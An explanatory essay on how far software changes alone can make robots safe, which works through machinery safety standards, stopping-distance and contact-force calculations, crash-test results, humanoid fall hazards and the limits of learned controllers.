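# Whether software changes alone can make robot behaviour reliably safe

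## What does "reliably safe" mean, and what can a software change alter?

A robot is a machine that takes readings from sensors and moves its parts, or its whole body, under the direction of a computer program. Robots include the jointed arms that weld car bodies, the wheeled machines that carry goods around warehouses, two-legged humanoids and driverless cars. All of them can hurt people because they move mass near them. Engineers can reduce the danger by changing the machine or its surroundings, with a lighter arm, a better brake or a fence. They can also change the program, which is usually far cheaper because a company can update the software on ten thousand robots overnight but cannot replace their brakes that way. This is why people want to know how much of a robot's safety software can supply by itself, and whether anyone can show in advance that a given program will keep people from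 harm.

One example is a wheeled robot with an arm on top. It picks up boxes in a warehouse and carries them down aisles where people also walk.

### From sensor to motor

A worker steps out from behind a rack in front of a mobile robot. A laser scanner on the robot's base sends out pulses of light, times their reflections from her legs and outputs a list of distances. The scanner is hardware, but the next three steps happen in software. Perception software groups the distances into objects and labels one of them a person, two metres ahead and moving left. Planning software combines that with the robot's task and picks a new path or a lower speed. Motor-control software converts the speed into a current for each motor, then compares the wheels' measured motion with the intended motion and corrects the difference, many times a second. Hardware then moves the robot. Power electronics deliver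 the current, the motors turn and the tyres grip the floor. This movement changes the scanner's next readings, and the cycle repeats.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, describes this circuit as a closed loop of perception, prediction, decision-making, action and adaptation. Safety engineers use a simpler description. IFA (2017), the occupational-safety institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a chain in which a sensor detects, logic processes and an actuator switches.

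Control software is the code and learned parameters that turn sensor readings into movement. Programmers may write its rules by hand. In a learned controller, numerical parameters set by training on data replace those rules. A software change is any change to the code or parameters, including retraining, that leaves the machine and its surroundings unchanged.

A software change can alter much of a warehouse robot's behaviour. It can lower the commanded wheel speed, change when the robot starts to slow down, keep the arm folded during travel, or classify more shapes as a person, such as someone crouching to tie a shoelace. It cannot add a second scanner at the back, make the base forty kilograms lighter or dry a wet floor.

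Many robots also have some check on the main controller. A safety filter is a small program that examines each command and alters or blocks unsafe ones, so installing one is a software change. A safety controller is a separate computer, built and checked for the purpose, that can stop or limit the robot whatever the main computer does. Adding one requires new hardware as well as a program to run on it. An interlock is a device that physically prevents a machine from acting until a safe condition holds, such as a gate switch that keeps a robot arm still while the gate is open.

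A software change can also make a robot more dangerous. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" to a machine in service can be physical or digital. A change qualifies if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs new guards or measures to keep it stable and strong enough. An update that let the warehouse robot corner faster with a full load might qualify if the robot then needed a wider base to stay upright.

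### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

Most of the vocabulary comes from factories. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard on the subject, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Some hazards are always present, such as a moving arm, while others appear without warning, such as a machine starting up while someone is reaching into it. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A moving robot arm is the same hazard whether or not anyone is nearby, but the risk is close to nil in an empty hall.

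ISO tells designers to assume that a hazard will eventually cause harm if no protective measure is taken, and not to treat a lack of past accidents as a sign of low risk. It defines a safe machine as one that can perform its intended function throughout its life with risk adequately reduced, so a robot that is harmless only because it is switched off does not qualify. Some risk remains even after adequate reduction, so nobody in this field should promise zero risk.

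A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately raise the risk. Stopping when a worker comes close is a safety function, but reading the label on a box is not, since a misread label only sends the box to the wrong shelf. IFA's examples include braking to a controlled halt and then applying a holding brake, keeping a descending part from crushing someone, and having a robot move out of the way when a person enters its danger zone. Functions for individual motors include "safe torque off", which withholds any energy that could turn the motor, and "safely-limited speed". The designer has to define each function precisely. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary by the German accident insurers' federation on the main standard for machine control systems, lists what a complete definition needs, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the time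 allowed, the resulting safe state and the machine's behaviour when the power fails.

A robot's safe state is a condition it can reach and hold in which it harms nobody. For many machines this is "off". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft revision of the second part of that control-system standard, keeps the release of energy as a basic safety principle but excepts machines in which loss of energy is itself a hazard, for example because a clamp would release a workpiece. The warehouse robot can easily fall under this exception. If all its power is cut while it holds a fifteen-kilogram box at shoulder height next to someone, the box falls unless the gripper and the joints lock mechanically. The robot is safe when its wheels are stopped, its arm is braked and its gripper is shut. To reach and hold that state after one part fails, another part has to keep working or lock by itself.

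A safety argument also applies only within certain limits. ISO has designers start by setting the limits of the machine: its intended use, reasonably foreseeable misuse, the space it needs and its lifetime. For robots, the closest useful concept is the operating domain, which is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which someone has argued that the robot is safe. A warehouse robot's domain might be dry, level concrete, aisles at least two metres wide, boxes of up to fifteen kilograms and adults on foot. If the robot is moved to a supermarket, with spilled milk and toddlers, the argument no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

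Verification and validation are also easy to confuse. Verification means showing that a system meets its stated specification, while validation means showing that the specification is the right one for the real use. Suppose the specification demands a full stop within half a second once a person is one metre away. Engineers time the robot repeatedly and it always meets that limit, so they have verified it. But if a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while it rolls towards her at 1.5, she covers 0.8 metres in half a second and the robot, braking evenly, covers almost 0.4. They collide even though the robot meets its specification. Engineers should have found this mistake during validation. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current first part of the control-system standard (ISO 13849-1), has separate clauses for verification and validation, and includes validation of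 the safety requirements themselves. A software change could fix the mistake in this example by making the robot start braking earlier, provided that the scanner can detect people far enough away.

### Why "reliably" needs a rate

ISO defines reliability as the ability to perform a required function without failing, under specified conditions and for a given period. The word is meaningless without those conditions and that period. A robot's cables, relays and brakes all fail eventually, so no robot can be expected never to fail, and the sensible question is how often it will.

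Machinery engineers use performance levels, a scale from a to e, to specify how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, leaving people without its protection. The permitted rates below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a manufacturer's technical guide. The last column is calculated from these rates for a fleet of 1,000 robots that run day and night, each with one such function, for a total of 8.76 million robot-hours a year.

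| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per year, 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 88 to 876 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 26 to 88 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 to 26 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 to 9 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.09 to 0.9 |

For a single robot, level d means one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years of non-stop running. For the fleet of 1,000, it means about one to nine a year, and a maker with 100,000 robots in service should expect a hundred times as many.

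A dangerous failure disables the stop function, but someone gets hurt only if a person then enters the robot's path and nothing else prevents the collision. The risk therefore depends on how often people cross that path. DGUV explains that the standard covers safety functions that a machine needs more than once a year. In a busy aisle, the robot may need to stop for someone every few minutes, so a worker will soon enter its path after an undetected failure.

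The rate applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, and IFA calculates it by adding up the rates of the components. Suppose that stopping the warehouse robot takes one scanner, one logic unit and eight motor drives, two for the wheels and six for the arm, and that each of the ten fails dangerously once in ten million hours. Their rates add up to 10⁻⁶ an hour, which lowers the function from level d to level c. When a sum is too high, IFA advises checking whether every drive included endangers the person at that spot, and redefining the function around those that do. The advice is sound, but it means the figure can improve without any change to the machine, so anyone who quotes a performance level should also state what the function is.

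Engineers calculate these rates rather than waiting a century to observe them. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report in the same series, describes one way to do this using Markov models, which represent a system as a set of states, such as working or failed, and assign a rate to each transition between them. The inputs include the typical life of a component and the share of faults that self-checks detect.

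Software fits badly into this scheme. ISO defines failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and notes that the concept does not apply to items consisting of software only, because a program does not wear out. A programming mistake is present from the first day and causes harm whenever the wrong input occurs. The rate of harm therefore depends on how often the warehouse produces that input, which cannot be worked out from component lifetimes. ISO does count software structure and the design process among the things that affect how often a safety function fails, but its standard handles the software itself mostly through rules on how people specify, write, review and test the code. A level d rating therefore combines a calculated figure for the hardware with rules for developing the code. According to DGUV, the software clause has no specific requirements for programs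 that use artificial intelligence, such as a learned controller.

ISO also wrote the standard with stationary factory machines in mind. It does not exclude mobile machines such as the warehouse robot, but ISO did not consider whether they need requirements of their own.

### Three claims in one question

The claim that software changes alone can make a robot reliably safe combines at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

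The most modest claim is that a software change can remove a particular hazard. Suppose a robot drives with its arm stretched out, so that the elbow passes at head height. Programmers change the code to keep the wheels still until the arm has folded. This removes the hazard, at least for as long as the software runs as written. To support the claim, someone has to compare the robot's behaviour before and after the change, and check that the change has not created a new hazard, such as the folded arm blocking part of the scanner's view.

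The claim that software can be the only protection is far more ambitious. The program would have to deal with every hazard in the operating domain, with no interlock or safety controller behind it. Those hazards include failures of the hardware it depends on, such as a severed cable that blocks its stop command. ISO describes the safety-related parts of a control system as hardware, or as hardware and software together, but never as software alone. This can fairly be called a quibble, since every program needs a computer to run on, and the European Union's regulation does let a company sell software by itself as a "safety component". The more important question is whether good enough software, on the ordinary hardware that the robot already has, could make further safeguards unnecessary, and counting software as a component does not settle that. Standards also rank protections in order of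 preference, which affects what a designer may leave to software.

Another claim is that someone can show beforehand that the software works, which concerns what people can know as much as it concerns the robot. A program might run for ten years without hurting anyone even though nobody could have shown on the day of release that it would. The warehouse's owner, the insurer and the workers in the aisle need an answer on that day, including a rate of harm and the operating domain it applies to.

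Software might remove many hazards and still not make a robot safe enough to operate without other protections. It might also be good enough on its own without anyone being able to show it. An engineer may be able to prove that a short program limits wheel speed, but have no comparable argument for the much larger program that recognises people. If a vendor demonstrates that an update has stopped a robot's arm from swinging into the aisle, that is good evidence that the update fixed that problem under the conditions tested. It doesn't establish whether the robot would be safe without its other protections, or how the software will behave in an aisle where nobody has tried it.

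## What do hardware and software each decide when a robot meets a person?

A robot can avoid hurting a person in its way by stopping before it reaches her or by touching her too gently to do harm. ISO/TS 15066 (2016), the ISO technical specification for robots that work beside people, allows for both. DGUV lists its methods as hand guiding, a safety-related stop, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people to stop in time. Power and force limiting accepts that contact will sometimes happen and keeps its force and pressure below fixed limits. With either of these two methods, software sets the robot's speed and when it reacts, while the robot's brakes, weight and surface determine what effect those settings have. Fairly simple physics can quantify the contributions of software and hardware.

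### Stopping before contact

Suppose the worker again walks towards the warehouse robot at 1.6 metres a second, but the robot now rolls towards her at only 1.0. The scanner and software need 0.1 seconds to detect her and command a stop, and the brakes then need 0.4 seconds to bring the robot to rest. In that half second she covers 0.8 metres, while the robot covers 0.1 before the brakes act and another 0.2 as it slows. The robot therefore has to start reacting when she is at least 1.1 metres away. In practice the distance must be greater, because the scanner's measurements have errors and people stretch out their hands.

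If the software reacted instantly, the distance would fall to 0.84 metres, because the worker walks 0.64 metres while the robot brakes and the robot rolls 0.2 metres. Faster software cannot reduce this distance for a robot arriving at 1.0 metre a second, because it depends on the brakes, the tyres and the floor. If the floor is wet and braking takes twice as long, the distance with the original software grows from 1.1 to 1.94 metres.

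Software does much better by slowing the robot down beforehand. At 0.5 metres a second, the same brakes need only 0.2 seconds, and the total distance is 0.58 metres even with the original delay. Halving the speed shortens the distance by 0.52 metres, twice as much as eliminating the delay would. The drawback for the warehouse's owner is a slower robot.

A robot that always stops in time can still be in a collision. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the contact limits, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask how a robot can remain safe if somebody runs into it while it is standing still. They also note that unforeseen human movement leaves some chance of contact however carefully the robot plans its path, so the force of a contact matters too.

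### How fast may a robot be moving when it touches someone?

The limits on how hard a robot may press or hit a person are based mostly on pain. The University of Mainz measured where pressure becomes painful at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how IFA had earlier developed requirements for workplaces with collaborative robots. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 drew on both. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried the limits over unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its current standard for installing industrial robots. The Mainz measurements used slow, sustained pressure. For a bump that lasts less than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows twice the force it allows for sustained contact, except on the skull, forehead and face.

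A force limit is not yet a speed limit, and a robot's programmers need a speed. Zanella and colleagues set out the steps between the two. They treat the robot as a single mass M moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. When the robot touches the body, the spring compresses, which slows the robot and pushes the body part along. Compression is greatest at the instant when both move at the same speed u. Momentum is the same before and after, so

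u = Mv / (M + m).

The kinetic energy that has gone missing by then is

½Mv² − ½(M + m)u² = ½μv², where μ = Mm / (M + m).

This energy is now in the spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k of energy. Setting the two equal, with F at the highest force allowed, gives the highest speed allowed:

v = F / √(μk).

The quantity μ combines both masses and is always smaller than either. This first peak of force doesn't depend on whether the robot bounces off or keeps pushing after the moment of greatest compression.

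*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest, which are a sustained force limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. The force limit doubles to 280 newtons for a brief bump. For a robot with a mass of 15 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 10.9 kilograms and the permitted speed is 0.54 metres a second. For a 60-kilogram robot, μ is 24 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 0.36 metres a second. The chest absorbs about 1.6 joules in both cases, roughly the energy needed to lift a litre of water by sixteen centimetres.

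The robot's mass in this formula is its effective mass, the share of its mass that contributes to the impact. ISO's rule of thumb is the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an empty-handed arm with 30 kilograms of moving parts has an effective mass of 15 kilograms. Picking up a 15-kilogram box raises that to 30 kilograms and lowers the permitted speed for contact with a person's chest from 0.54 to 0.43 metres a second. Software can make that adjustment if it has the box's weight.

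The table applies the formula to three body parts, using the values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list. In the "trapped" rows, the body part is against a wall or table and cannot move away. Zanella and colleagues represent this by treating its mass as infinite, so μ equals the robot's full effective mass. These rows use the force limit for sustained contact.

| Contact | Force limit | Speed limit, 15 kg robot | Speed limit, 60 kg robot |
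|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 0.54 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Chest, trapped | 140 N | 0.23 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Face, free to move | 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| Face, trapped | 65 N | 0.06 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 1.35 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| Hand, trapped | 140 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

A robot's weight has little effect on its speed limit around a hand that is free to move, because the hand is so light that any robot knocks it aside. If the hand is trapped, a robot with four times the mass has to move at half the speed. Pinning the hand against a table cuts the lighter robot's limit to a tenth of what it is when the hand is free.

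The specification is weak on this point. It lowers the force limit for sustained contact but, as Zanella and colleagues read it, still uses the body part's ordinary mass in the formula, as if a trapped hand could recoil. That reading allows the 15-kilogram robot to approach a hand at 0.67 metres a second. On the same spring model, the force on a hand that cannot move would then be about 710 newtons, five times the limit. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) compares several readings of the document, some with the tabulated body mass and some with an infinite one, and identifies contact cases for which the document offers no model. A programmer could follow a defensible reading and still set a speed limit several times too high.

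The reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the 2025 standard has a similar problem. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the mode treats any contact below 0.25 metres a second as safe. By the formula, a 15-kilogram robot at that speed presses on a face with about 126 newtons, nearly twice the specification's limit for faces.

Shape matters as well as weight. The limits cover both force and pressure, and a small contact area concentrates the pressure. Where pressure is the binding limit, doubling the contact area permits twice the speed, according to Zanella and colleagues. A sharp corner on the gripper can therefore undo the benefit of a carefully rounded arm. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, standards expert Nelson Shea says that a robot that limits its own power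 and force still needs a guard if it is handling a knife.

### The best case for software

Software matters more, in a couple of ways, than it has seemed so far, with the builders fixing M, the human body fixing F, k and m, and the programmers choosing only v.

Effective mass depends on posture. An arm that strikes with only its forearm swinging has a lower effective mass than one with its whole weight lined up behind the blow. Software can choose the posture, at least on an arm with more joints than the task requires. Zanella and colleagues calculated the effective mass of a Franka Panda, a light research arm, at points five centimetres apart throughout its workspace and in twenty directions at each point. The average permitted speed for contact with a chest free to recoil was 1.55 metres a second. Using ISO's constant mass instead of the calculated values reduced the average to 57 per cent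 of that speed. But ISO's figure isn't always the more cautious one, because the true effective mass is higher in some postures.

Knowing who is nearby makes an even bigger difference. If the software cannot tell which body part the arm might hit, or whether that part could be trapped, it has to assume a trapped face. Combined with ISO's constant mass, this assumption lowers the Panda's speed limit from 1.55 to 0.10 metres a second. The arm, motors and brakes are the same in both cases, so the fifteenfold difference comes from information alone, which is a strong argument for software.

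It also makes people's safety depend on that information being right. Force rises in proportion to speed, and the Panda's average limit for hitting a face that is free to move is 0.22 metres a second. If the software predicts contact with the chest and so moves the arm at 1.55 metres a second, but the arm hits a face, the force is about seven times the limit. Zanella and colleagues write that most industrial installations don't attempt such tracking, partly because the technology is not yet mature or reliable enough and partly because smaller firms prefer something simpler and cheaper. These firms assume the worst case and accept a slow robot.

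A more radical idea is to change the arm's effective mass through control. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi drive the motors so that the arm yields to a push as a lighter arm would, then use the lower mass in the speed formula. In their simulations, this let the arm move faster within the same limits. But the arm can imitate a lighter one only after its sensors register the push and its motors respond. The spring model gives a rough time limit for this, since the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds after first touch. For a 15-kilogram robot, that is about 33 milliseconds with a chest, 11 with a face and 4 with a free hand. The idea therefore seems plausible for a chest but doubtful for a face, and a crash test would have to show whether a real robot can react in time.

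### Crash tests with robots

In the 2000s, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) drove a lightweight robot arm into a standard crash-test dummy to measure how badly it could injure a person. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes the tests, which took place at the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club. The arm weighed 14 kilograms, had a torque sensor in each of its seven joints, and hit the dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2.0 metres a second. Instruments recorded head acceleration, neck forces and chest compression, which ADAC converted into the car industry's injury measures. One of these, the Head Injury Criterion, combines how strongly and how long a blow accelerates the head. Every measure fell in the lowest quarter of the range that Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety programme, marks green.

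The arm also had collision-detection software, which compared the torques in the joints with those that the arm's own motion should produce and treated a discrepancy as a collision. Within a millisecond of detecting a collision, it could switch the arm from following its path to giving way. This reaction did not change the injury measures in fast impacts with the dummy's head. The peak of the blow lasted six to ten milliseconds and was practically over before the joint torques began to rise. The team then triggered the reaction from an accelerometer at the point of impact, which is about as close to instant detection as possible. The measures still didn't improve, because the motors could not take energy out of the arm fast enough.

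That is strong evidence against relying on quick reactions in a hard, fast collision, since better software could hardly have had better information. But the collisions were not necessarily dangerous. With the software's reaction switched off, the team then struck a volunteer in the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres a second and on the head at up to 1.5, and observed no injury. The light arm protected him without help from the detector. The team concluded that soft padding would effectively reduce such impacts.

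They also tested industrial arms weighing 54, 235 and about 2,350 kilograms on a replica of the dummy's head. The Head Injury Criterion barely differed between the two heaviest, despite the tenfold difference in weight. In the spring model, once the robot is much heavier than the head, μ is practically the mass of the head, so extra robot mass makes almost no difference. A robot with an effective mass of about 17 kilograms already produces 90 per cent of the greatest possible force. Being struck on the head by an enormous robot at 2 metres a second is much like running into a wall at that speed, which is painful but seldom fatal.

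The Head Injury Criterion was a poor guide to lesser harm, though, because the car industry developed it to separate life-threatening injuries from survivable ones. When Haddadin and colleagues calculated the forces on individual bones under pessimistic assumptions, they found that a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1.0 metres a second could break most bones of the face. They nonetheless considered ISO's rules at the time, which included a speed limit of 0.25 metres a second, far too strict. The present limits for the face are stricter still because they are based on pain. Physics doesn't determine whether limits should prevent deaths, fractures or pain, and programmers could reasonably defend limits that differ by a factor of ten or more depending on which they choose.

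Data on mild injuries might narrow the gap, but they are scarce because researchers can't ethically injure volunteers to collect them. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes preliminary experiments that used pigs' feet in place of human hands.

### Why trapped people remain in danger

All of this concerned people who could move away from the blow. To study people who couldn't, Haddadin and colleagues simulated a head held against something solid, with the arm striking the upper jaw. Each robot braked as hard as it could from the moment of contact. The jaw breaks at about 660 newtons. At 2 metres a second, the 14-kilogram arm reached 1,200 newtons, the 54-kilogram arm 2,200, the 235-kilogram arm 5,100 and the largest 23,600. Every arm broke the jaw, including the one built to work beside people. At 1 metre a second, the lightest arm stayed just below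 the limit, at 600 newtons.

When the head is trapped, the harm no longer levels off as the arm gets heavier. The head can't be knocked aside, so it has to absorb the energy of the whole arm, and the motors can remove only part of that energy before the bone breaks. Even if the control software brakes perfectly on contact, there is still a twentyfold difference between the lightest arm and the heaviest. Only a lower speed before contact or a lighter arm would have helped much, and software can provide only the lower speed.

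Even a light, slow robot arm can trap someone dangerously when it is almost straight, because a small torque in the joints then produces a very large force along the arm. People use the same effect when they push a stalled car with locked elbows. A criterion based on head acceleration does not detect this danger, since the robot's hand hardly accelerates as it advances.

Collision detection worked in this case. In a simplified calculation, a rigid arm without detection could break a trapped jaw from more than 27 centimetres short of full stretch. Software that reacted once the torque reached a tenth of the maximum shrank the dangerous zone to about 2 centimetres. The team then simulated the flexible arm at its full joint speed, with the threshold at 2 per cent. The software detected the contact and pulled the arm back before the force reached 660 newtons, even at the last position where the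 jaw could have broken. A controller has time to react to a slow squeeze, but not to a fast blow. Software can also stop the arm from straightening near people, which Haddadin and colleagues thought would be no great loss for ordinary tasks.

These clamping results are simulations, but Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) measured similar physical collisions in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*. They recorded 2,250 collisions between three robot arms and a force gauge that imitates the back of a hand. The gauge was fixed in some collisions and free to slide away in others. The team fitted the arms with AIRSKIN, a commercial soft cover containing air-pressure sensors. The cover could act as padding only, or its sensors could also signal the robot to stop.

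The results for one of the arms, the UR10e, separate the two contributions well. When the gauge could slide away, padding alone cut the peak force by about 40 per cent. Switching on the sensors added nothing, just as the DLR tests would lead one to expect. When the gauge was fixed, the pattern reversed:

| UR10e against a fixed gauge | Change in peak force |
|---|---|
| Padding only | −6% |
| Stricter safety settings only | −7% |
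| Padding and stricter settings | −21% |
| Skin sensor triggering an ordinary protective stop | −10% |
| Skin sensor triggering the emergency stop | −56% |

All of these figures are relative to the bare arm on its most permissive settings. The last two rows used the same skin and differed only in the kind of stop it triggered, so most of the 56 per cent comes from the robot's reaction rather than the foam. But the emergency stop held the arm in place instead of letting it bounce off, so it kept pressing on the gauge, though with less than the 140 newtons allowed.

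Another arm, the KUKA iiwa, provides even better evidence that software and settings protect people on an unchanged machine. It has torque sensors in its joints and can stop when they register an unexpected load. With this stop and the skin's stop both switched off, the force on the fixed gauge exceeded 500 newtons, the top of the gauge's range, even at low speeds. But the built-in stop needs the torque sensors, so an old arm without them can't get the same protection from an update.

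Padding fits neatly into the energy calculation. A cover of stiffness s that can compress by a distance d stores ½sd² before it is flat, and the body doesn't have to absorb that part. The permitted speed becomes

v = √(F²/(μk) + sd²/μ).

Svarny and colleagues calculate that a sixteen-millimetre AIRSKIN cover doubles the UR10e's speed limit for sustained contact with a trapped hand, from 0.13 to 0.26 metres a second, with no increase in force. The cover costs between 9,000 and 16,000 euros.

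The measurements also show that the formula can be wrong in both directions. In some cases the arms could move at up to four times the speed it prescribed without exceeding the impact limit. Yet the mass that the team inferred from the measured impacts was sometimes five times the calculated effective mass, apparently because the motors kept pushing during the impact. Errors this large are hard to predict by calculation. DGUV therefore requires companies to measure the contact forces of such robots with suitable instruments to show that they comply. A new speed limit set in software also needs this test, even if calculations suggest it is safe.

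### When stopping is the dangerous part

The crudest way to stop a robot is to cut its power immediately, which engineers call a Category 0 stop. This usually works on an arm that is bolted to the floor and has good brakes, but on a two-legged robot it creates a new hazard. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that without power, the robot can no longer catch itself or come down under control. The author, Nathan Bivans, is the technology chief of FORT Robotics, which sells safety controllers, but here he is only describing mechanics.

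A standing humanoid robot is tall and has small feet, so its motors keep it upright by correcting its lean many times a second. When it walks, it is often already tipping towards the place where its next foot will land. If the power is cut, the corrections stop, and the robot either folds at the knees because its joints go slack or topples in one piece because brakes lock them. A weight balanced a metre above the ground and leaning by two degrees takes little more than a second to lean past forty degrees. Someone standing beside the robot would have about that long to notice and step away.

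A fall involves far more energy than a bump. Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, a plausible figure for a fall to the floor, it releases 129 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 1,000 joules. A fifteen-kilogram box would have to fall almost seven metres to match that. Haddadin and colleagues cite experiments on cadaver heads in which 50 to 100 joules caused skull fractures and more than 200 tore blood vessels. A person under a falling robot would receive only part of the 1,000 joules, but she might well be trapped against the floor, and a trapped person under a heavy machine is the worst combination in the tables above.

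Speed limits do little to reduce the energy a robot would release if it fell. A 129-kilogram machine rolling or walking at 1 metre a second has about 65 joules of kinetic energy, which software can reduce to zero by making it stand still. It also has 1,000 joules of potential energy because it is heavy and upright, and that energy remains while it stands still to let someone pass.

Makers of humanoids said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that they knew of no one whom one of their robots had seriously hurt or killed. Most of these robots have worked away from people or in small numbers, though, so their record is a poor guide to what will happen in a crowded warehouse. Michele Silva of the safety-engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the newspaper that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". An ISO panel is working on a standard for such machines.

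Several companies are trying to make a robot's fall less harmful or to prevent it. Neura Robotics of Germany has a two-legged model of about 80 kilograms that first tries to regain its balance if, for example, a knee stops responding. If it can't, its founder David Reger says, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. That keeps the falling weight within a small area, which would help a person two metres away but do less for somebody kneeling at the robot's feet. The account in Mint gives no test results, and folding up reliably would be difficult after a joint has failed.

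Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, builds robots with long arms and a wheeled base instead of legs. The base holds the battery and electronics, so most of the weight is near the floor and the robot stays standing if the power fails. "It will not fall," the co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the newspaper. A low, wide base does stay upright without software, but Qin's claim is too strong for a machine that might hold a heavy box at full reach or corner quickly. Cobot, a Californian maker of wheeled robots with arms, relies on low energy in general. Its machines move at walking speed and have a weak grip.

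In Agility Robotics' *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware* (2026), the company's Jonathan Hurst argues that any controller, learned or not, can affect the world only through the robot's friction, inertia and springiness. He thinks safety requires perception and intelligent choices, but also motors and joints that reliably apply safe forces. He owns shares in a company that sells hardware, so he has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the crash tests point to the same conclusion.

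Good software can still make a humanoid much safer before anything fails. It can keep the robot away from people, stop it from carrying a heavy load past them, or make it sit down when someone comes close, as Digit 5 is meant to do. Lowering the centre of mass by 0.4 metres in advance halves the energy of a later fall. But the robot needs about a second of power and two working knees to sit down, and people beside it have most reason to fear a sudden loss of either.

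## How much does safety depend on training data?

A programmer can limit a robot's speed near people with one line of code. Rules for recognising a crouching person or gripping a torn box without dropping it are much harder to write, because programmers would have to anticipate every posture and every tear. Many developers therefore have robots learn these skills from data. How the controller acts in a given situation then depends heavily on whether the data included similar situations.

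### How a robot learns from examples and mistakes

The most common training method is imitation. For example, a person steers a robot arm by remote control to take a box off a shelf, while a computer records the camera images and joint movements many times a second. Training then adjusts the controller's parameters until it responds to each recorded image with nearly the same movement the person made. If the person always kept the arm clear of the shelf's edge, the controller may learn to do the same. But the recordings don't include the person's reason for doing so, so the controller may stop keeping clear of the edge when the shelf looks different.

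The alternative is trial and error, which engineers call reinforcement learning. The controller tries out movements, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes those movements more likely. This can produce skills that nobody demonstrated, but the controller has to make mistakes to learn. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey of the field, points out that physical trials are expensive and that unsafe ones have very different consequences from a chatbot's bad sentence.

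Much current research concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models. *VLSA* (2025) describes how such a model encodes camera images and a plain-language instruction, combines the two and decodes the result into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Training on images and text can teach the model what a box looks like, but not how hard a particular robot arm should squeeze it.

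### Is retraining a software change?

Retraining counts as a software change, and it reaches a fleet like any other update, such as the Waymo release that changed how the company's cars predict other vehicles' movements. But a developer can retrain a controller on new data without changing its code. Someone has to collect that data with real robots and people or generate it in a simulator.

The company may therefore install only software, but the work behind it can involve more than programming. If a warehouse robot misjudges people in wheelchairs, its programmers may be unable to fix the problem until someone records or simulates people in wheelchairs. Retraining is also harder to check than a new rule, since it can change many parameters at once and make the robot worse at something it used to do well. In a survey also called *Physical AI*, Gao and colleagues accordingly require validation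 of new parameters before release.

### How small errors add up

Standard statistical learning assumes that a system will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. A robot breaks this assumption because its movements affect what its cameras record next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors can compound as a result. Their bound on how much worse a system can perform than the expert it imitates grows with the square of the task's length.

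Suppose a controller errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations like those in the demonstrations, and the task has T steps. In the worst case, the first error puts the robot somewhere no demonstration covered, and it gets every remaining step wrong. An error at the first step then costs T bad steps, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

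which is of order εT².

If a robot reaches into a shelf for 20 seconds and chooses a movement ten times a second, T is 200. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it makes an average of 0.2 bad movements per reach if it recovers from each error at once, and about 19 if the first error makes every later movement bad. (The formula gives 20, which is slightly too high because only one error can be the first.) Doubling the length of the task raises the average to 0.4 with instant recovery and to about 70 without it.

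Real robots often do better than this worst case, since the camera view from an arm that has drifted a centimetre is usually still similar to views in the training data. But demonstrations by a skilled person contain few examples of correcting a drift.

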